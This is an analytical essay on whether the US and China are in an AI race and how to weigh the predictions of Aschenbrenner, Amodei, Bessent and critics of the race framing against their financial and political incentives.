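Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for an American lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He compared the advantage superintelligence would give to the technological lead of 20 to 30 years that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He reasoned that if superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thought China could compete by building power plants and data centres faster than America and by stealing American algorithms.

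Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI, and admitted that he did not know its intentions. Readers often remember the essay as a forecast that China will race, but he wanted America to "operate under the assumption" of an all-out Chinese effort. Like buying fire insurance, planning on that assumption can be sensible even if the event is unlikely, provided that the precaution does little harm.

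Aschenbrenner named developments he thought would spur Beijing to act, including the early automation of software engineering and enormous investments in computing. Amodei noted that by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, yet Beijing had not pooled its chips when Transformer examined its policy that spring. This counts against Aschenbrenner's expectation but doesn't refute it, because he set no date.

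He also saw few ways to avoid a race. China might prove incompetent or regulate its AI companies too heavily, but he wouldn't count on either. He called an international safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that dominance was at stake. He may have dismissed a treaty too quickly, since in the earlier models, governments that fear disaster enough and trust each other can both do best by holding back.

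The industry wanted only part of what he asked for. A vast programme of data centres would suit AI companies, but he also wanted them to secure their research against spies, which is expensive and slows their work. He wanted America to have a lead partly so that it could use the lead to improve safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment.

Aschenbrenner then founded a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. It took its first investment on 1 November 2024 and had about $9.3 billion in regulatory assets by March 2026 (kiankyars, 2026, *Situational Awareness LP*). *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) credited him with influence from Silicon Valley to Washington. Fortune (2026) reported that the fund's largest holding was a fuel-cell company and that Aschenbrenner appeared to be betting on electricity and computing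 power. His investments would probably rise in value if America followed his advice to build.

The fund is a costly signal, and so good evidence, that Aschenbrenner expected AI to advance quickly. It is almost no evidence of what he thought Beijing would do, because its holdings would pay off if companies kept buying power and chips, whether or not China raced. The holdings also gave him a new reason to keep making the prediction. The essay came before the fund, which is consistent with his investing in what he believed, but also with his having planned the fund all along.

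The bet was risky. In July 2026 AI shares fell, and the fund, which had borrowed heavily, sold about $16 billion of shares to the investment firm Citadel within a day, 华尔街见闻 reported. It kept about $5 billion of shares in Anthropic. In November Aschenbrenner was considering trading with borrowed money again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The losses don't discredit the essay, because share prices can collapse while a technology keeps improving.

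### Amodei's plan for the democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei set out an "entente strategy", a name that Transformer traced to a RAND draft. A coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior, while offering to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually even its adversaries would be better off giving up the competition.

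Amodei was advocating a plan more than forecasting a race, and he called the plan his "current guess". It included a way for the race to end, but only on the coalition's terms. A Chinese official could reasonably have read it as a threat accompanied by an offer.

The plan suited Anthropic, which wanted to build quickly and would gain from weaker Chinese competitors. But Amodei has been consistent about it. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged Amodei's January 2026 essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". In that essay Amodei called humanity's passage into the age of AI "turbulent and inevitable", which means the technology is coming, not that countries have to race for it. In May 2026 Anthropic again asked for tighter export controls and argued that safety talks with China were most likely to succeed if America kept its lead in computing power.

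Amodei has also changed his mind in public. In 2023 he told Congress that pausing American AI would hand power to adversaries, as Abiri reported. In September 2026 he himself proposed slowing down, arguing that researchers could now make good use of the extra time. Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is some evidence that he takes the danger seriously, and it suggests that he doesn't think China is close enough for six weeks to decide the outcome.

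A reader can believe that Amodei is sincere and still reject his plan. A critic in Current Affairs considered him one of the most thoughtful technology leaders but found his view of international relations "shockingly simplistic".

### Bessent's two audiences

In the spring of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that failing to win in AI would be "game over". According to Transformer, he also wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. Neither remark includes a date or a condition, and the second equates safety with American leadership, so no accident in an American laboratory could count against it.

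At about the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. A negotiator could plausibly talk like this for two reasons. He may want his counterparts to think that America is happy to race, so that they offer more for a deal. Or he may want to protect himself at home from the charge of being soft on China. Either motive would lead him to say the same things in public, so one can't tell from his words which he had.

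His conduct is more revealing, since he defended H200 sales that are hard to reconcile with "game over". He may still believe that American leadership matters a great deal.

### The same questions for people who oppose a race

In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná argued that the language of an AI race "is not politically neutral", because American companies use it to win investment and avoid regulation. The Chinese government would benefit if Americans agreed and relaxed their chip restrictions.

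Chinese leaders also speak differently at home. Abiri quoted Xi telling senior officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and a scientist writing in People's Daily in 2025 that AI was a strategic height for "competition among major powers". Beijing Review's criticism of American rhetoric does not mention this.

Paraná's argument is more balanced than this might suggest. He accepts that the rivalry is real and describes Chinese advances and American restrictions as provoking each other. But the editors of a state magazine would be unlikely to print an article arguing that China was racing recklessly, so their publishing his article reveals little about Chinese intentions, even if he means every word.

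Campaigners against superintelligence have a different interest, because a campaign for a moratorium needs people to believe that superintelligence can be stopped. The physicist Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he called Amodei's strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. Elsewhere he described people who argue that superintelligence is inevitable and that their own group had therefore better build it. His suspicion is fair, since a company building superintelligence benefits from the belief that nobody can stop it. The same caution applies to campaigners' claims, including MIRI's list of encouraging Chinese statements.

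Opponents of racing can also make financial sacrifices for their views. A researcher who resigns from an AI company gives up a large salary, which is good evidence that they believe the work is dangerous. But like Aschenbrenner's investments, a resignation is evidence of only one belief, since someone who resigns in despair may be convinced that the race will go on.

The most useful question to ask people who deny that China is racing is what would change their minds. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) called the story of an AGI race "powerful, yet misleading". Such a denial is more useful if it comes with a test. The Transformer article offered one when it stated that a serious government effort to build AGI would require Beijing to centralise its computing power. If Beijing did so, readers could expect the author to reconsider.

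### Does a motive make a prediction false?

Wang and OpenAI both stood to gain in early 2025 by warning that China was catching up, and they were right. Wang wrote that Chinese models were no longer a year behind, and OpenAI wrote that America's lead was narrowing. By December 2026, the gap between the two countries' best publicly available models was about three months. Altman also stood to gain in 2017, but nobody has found the project he described. Their motives were similar, so motives can't explain why the predictions turned out true or false.

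If a lobbyist would predict a race whether or not one was coming, the prediction isn't evidence either way, and a reader who thought a race 40 percent likely should still think so afterwards. The reader would be equally wrong to lower that estimate because the speaker is a lobbyist or to raise it because the speaker sounds sure.

People who would profit from proving a claim usually produce their evidence if they have it, so their failure to produce any can be evidence against the claim. Suppose an intelligence official in 2017 thought a secret Chinese AGI project 20 percent likely. Suppose also that Altman would have had a 50 percent chance of being able to name a source if the project existed, and no chance if it didn't. After hearing only "I've heard things" from him, the official should have lowered the estimate to about 11 percent.

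People who predict an AI race often sincerely believe what it is in their interest to say. Someone who believes that AI will decide the fate of nations is more likely than most people to found an AI company or an AI fund, and will then profit when others share the belief. People also find it easy to believe claims that make them money. In either case they aren't lying, and looking for a lie won't show whether they are right.

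We can tell what people who predict a race believe only when their beliefs conflict with their interests. For example, a company head who expects China to win if America slows down should oppose a slowdown even when it would protect the company's own lead. Counting China's chips is a better way to learn whether a race is coming than studying the people who predict one.
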